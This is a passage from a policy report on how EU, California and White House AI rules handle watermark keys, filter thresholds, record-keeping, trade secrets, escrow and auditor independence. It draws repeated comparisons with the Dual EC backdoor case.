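| California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | Image, video and audio generators with over a million monthly users | Nobody, but the public gets a detector | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| California frontier-model law (SB 53) | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The public, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
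| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | No legal penalty |

### Watermarks under EU law

Article 50 requires companies to mark AI output so that software can recognise it. Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, and those already on the market had until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) confirms that the grace period ended that day, so the duty and the fine now apply to both old and new systems.

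The practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Six independent experts wrote it after taking comments from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. A company that doesn't sign has to convince each national authority separately that its own measures are adequate.

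The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires most images, audio and video to carry both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs neither.

The Code requires signatories to protect the private keys that sign the metadata, except where the setting makes this impossible, for example when a model runs on a user's own computer. It has no such rule for watermark keys, though it does require signatories to secure the detector if open access could compromise the marks. A signatory that left its watermark key unprotected would probably break that rule. But no provision requires signatories to generate the key at random, count its copies or record who has access to it.

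The Code also requires a detector to include in its result any additional information that a watermark carries. Read literally, this would cover an identifier that leads to a user's account. It would not expose a company that traced people by giving each of them a different key, since the mark itself would then carry no message.

Signatories must also give independent researchers, journalists and regulators free use of detectors, with no limit on the number of requests. That would be enough for the 3,000-file test of false alarms described earlier. Google, which announced in July that it was signing, puts daily limits on its public website, so researchers would need another form of access. Companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts for now, because short texts give unreliable results.

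Companies must measure their detectors' error rates on varied samples, including content their own systems did not produce. The Code sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require companies to state or justify the score at which a detector reports a match. A green-list detector set at 4 raises thousands of times as many false alarms as one set at 5.66, but the higher setting misses more marked text. A company could report a low error rate with either setting. Signatories promise to seek "the best possible balance" between reliability and other qualities, but they don't have to record the alternatives they rejected.

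The record can contain little detail. Signatories must describe "at a high-level" how they follow the Code. They test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and hiring outside testers is optional. An authority that gives its reasons can demand this description and "access to their marking and detection solutions". Such access could mean the watermark key or only a working detector, a difference that would matter a great deal to an investigator.

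Users can download a signed copy of a detection result that includes a hash of the content, an identifier for the detector and the time. A court could use this copy to work out which alarm level applied, but only if the company had also kept a dated log of its settings, which the Code does not require.

### Better rules for other systems

Annex IV of the AI Act has a much better rule for thresholds, but it applies mostly to other products. It lists the technical documentation required for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control. The maker must give the rationale for its key design choices, describe the trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements, keep dated and signed test reports, and record relevant changes over the system's life. A company whose software rejects job applicants who score below 0.60 would struggle to meet these documentation requirements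 without explaining why it chose that threshold.

This is close to the threshold record proposed in the previous section. However, a filter that stops a general chatbot from helping with weapons doesn't normally make the chatbot high-risk. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that being a "safety component" is one of the main ways a system qualifies as high-risk. But the term mainly applies to critical infrastructure and regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. The EU will therefore require fuller reasons for a threshold in recruitment software than for one in a bioweapons filter.

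Lewis Silkin gives the new start dates for the documentation rules as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Systems already on sale by then can stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that one unit lawfully sold before the date can extend this exemption to later units of the same model. A company could argue that moving a threshold does not change the design.

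Chatbot filters are more likely to come under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have a separate code of practice from July 2025. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers who sign it report to the AI Office on each model's risks, the measures taken against them, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. The code lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one possible measure. But developers justify the risk of the model as a whole, and they could do so without saying why they picked 0.90 over 0.80.

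The AI Office can ask for more, and the Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the maximum fine for breaching the general-purpose rules is the same as for unmarked output.

A developer may also change a threshold because a competitor has done so first. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office and the code's signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in July. These let a developer consider deploying a less safe model if its competitors already have. The AI Office said developers could invoke them only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence and procedures. A company that loosened a filter on these grounds would therefore need a written case, which might be the closest current practice comes to recording why a threshold was changed.

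### California's two laws

California's AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers postponed to 2 August 2026, resembles Article 50 but does not cover text. A company must offer a free detector and put a hidden disclosure in its images, video and audio. Where feasible, the disclosure must include the company's name, the system and version, the time, and a unique identifier. The detector may not reveal personal information, but the company could still keep a list linking identifiers to accounts. The law doesn't require the company to record how it generates the identifiers or any key used for the disclosure.

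In California's SB 53, the frontier-model law signed in September 2025, "thresholds" are levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help substantially with a biological weapon, not the scores at which filters act. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess these capabilities, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

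A developer that wrote its filter settings into the framework would thus have to explain changes to them in public. The law doesn't require developers to include these settings, so the easiest way to avoid explaining a change is to leave them out. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, so a company that promised a strict filter and loosened it without saying so could face a penalty.

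Neither law requires an outside audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits of the largest developers from 2026, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### The White House accord

Outside auditors are central to the accord President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

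webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers. Each company runs internal controls on its models, covering areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

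The accord doesn't mention keys, thresholds or records of how a company chose them. The controls clearly include a bioweapons filter but probably not a watermark. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". A filter whose threshold was set too high to save money still operates as intended, just as the Dual EC products that passed federal certification computed the algorithm correctly.

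The remaining deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), leave room to correct this. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

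So the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Auditors would have something definite to check if the standards required a written reason and measured error rates for every threshold. If the standards only required each company to have a filter, an auditor could approve almost any setting.

### What trade-secret law protects

In the EU and the United States, information is broadly a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A watermark key clearly meets this definition, and a threshold probably does too. A company can show either to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection, but publishing the value ends the protection permanently.

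Trade secret law mainly protects owners against people who take or leak their secrets, and gives them a much weaker basis for refusing a regulator with legal powers. Under the AI Act, authorities may ask only for what is strictly necessary and must keep trade secrets confidential. Bontcheva and colleagues note that the same protection covers what authorities obtain under the marking code. An authority may see the source code of a high-risk system only after it has found the documents and tests insufficient.

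SB 53 lets a developer redact its public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is useful because readers can see that something is missing. Readers of the Dual EC standard had to notice for themselves that it gave no origin for P and Q.

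Companies may claim secrecy for more than keys and thresholds. An embarrassing false-positive rate, for example, can have commercial value because a rival could use it in an advertisement. But customers need the rate to know how often the filter will block them by mistake. A rule on records would have to name the entries a company must disclose, or companies would tend to classify the embarrassing ones as secrets.

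### Choosing who sees the record

Publication is best for anything outsiders can check for themselves, and it would have been the right rule for Q. Even when settings are private, publication can cover the commitment, the measured error rates, the dates of changes and the criteria for choosing a threshold, while the key stays secret.

A government can also publish the criteria it uses. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urges Trump to release the voluntary framework under which federal agencies review frontier models. The coalition, organized by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. The coalition does not ask for keys or thresholds. Publishing the reviewers' questions would not reveal the answers, and it would let outsiders point out missing questions. If NIST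 had published its reasoning about Dual EC in 2005, other cryptographers could have told the agency that it was asking the wrong question.

A record that only a regulator sees is better protected, and a regulator can compel a company to produce it. But the public then depends on the regulator's competence and motives. NIST, for example, had no elliptic-curve experts when it accepted the NSA's constants. A government may also have its own uses for a secret such as a watermark key, since anyone who holds the key can privately test whether a leaked memo or an anonymous pamphlet came from a particular AI model.

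Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines. The NSA is part of the intelligence community he leads. None of the coverage connects this with Dual EC. The accord gives the task force no right to any key, but if the task force ever acquired one, the public would have to trust its intentions much as users of P and Q had to trust the NSA's.

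An accredited auditor can examine the confidential parts of a record and publish a conclusion. An auditor may have more specialised staff than a regulator and less interest in using the key, but a stronger reason to please the company.

Under escrow, a third party stores the record and opens it only in agreed circumstances, such as a court order or the company's closure. A commitment stops a company from later claiming a different value, but nobody can open it if the company loses the original value or refuses to reveal it. Escrow solves this problem because the third party also has a copy. The team that made the seeds for the NIST curves kept no copy of the phrase it used, and a copy in a lawyer's safe would have preserved it.

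The marking code includes a limited form of escrow. If a company closes down or otherwise withdraws its own detector without replacing it, it must give the detector to the authorities, under confidentiality and security safeguards, so that they can still recognise old content.

Escrowing a watermark key creates another copy that must be kept secret, much like the "escrow key" to Dual EC in Certicom's patent application. A company can reduce the risk by splitting the key. Suppose the key is 6. The company picks a random number, say 3, and computes 6 ⊕ 3 = 5, using the bit-by-bit XOR from the second section. It gives the 3 to one holder and the 5 to another. With a real key and a random number of the same length, neither holder alone learns anything about the key, but together they can recover it by computing 3 ⊕ 5 = 6.

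These options work best together. A company could publish its commitments, error rates and criteria, and give an auditor the threshold, the list of exempt customers and the logs. A regulator would need the power to read the auditor's working papers. Only the watermark key would need to be held in escrow, split into two or more parts. No current instrument combines the options in this way.

### Auditors, cost and leaks

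Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord requires independent assessments without specifying who is qualified to do them, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. One might hire the firm that helped design its filter, or leave the riskiest parts of its system out of the audit contract.

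She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships before work begins, defined criteria, and independent review of the auditors' quality. She also wants reports to show what the auditor left out. This would be especially useful for thresholds, since a report that covered the filter's accuracy but not its settings or exemptions could easily give customers too much confidence. She cites a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and the certification company AIUC as a promising step towards more rigorous assessments. It combines a standard examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

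Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from a rule that favours accredited auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary that also calls for rules under the accord, argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes a permanent role for third-party oversight, with scrutiny matched to the risk. The consultancy declares its interest and leaves accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability for others to settle. The commercial motive is a reason to examine these proposals closely, but the gap in the accord is real.

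The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, published a more detailed plan in January 2026. The plan describes four levels of assurance, rising from short audits with limited access to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Dual EC shows that the upper levels matter for hidden parameters, because an auditor who assumes good faith would accept a company's account of how it chose a key instead of checking it.

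Cost is a weaker objection for the six companies in the accord than for small companies. Desai warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers. Checking a threshold takes little computing time, and most of the expense would come from giving the auditor secure access to the logs.

The risk of leaks is a more serious objection, because each additional person who reads the records is another target for thieves. An auditor can limit this risk by reading the sensitive entries on the company's premises and taking away only hashes and conclusions. With the joint procedure described earlier, the auditor never sees a watermark key.

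Even with confidentiality agreements and secure rooms, the company still pays the auditor, so it can respond to a finding it dislikes by narrowing the next contract or hiring someone else. Financial auditing has had the same problem for decades. Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor large consulting fees in addition to audit fees. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors' work.

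Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor. AI regulators could instead choose the auditor themselves, with the companies paying into a common fund. The Commission can already appoint experts to evaluate general-purpose models, which takes the choice of evaluator away from the company under review.
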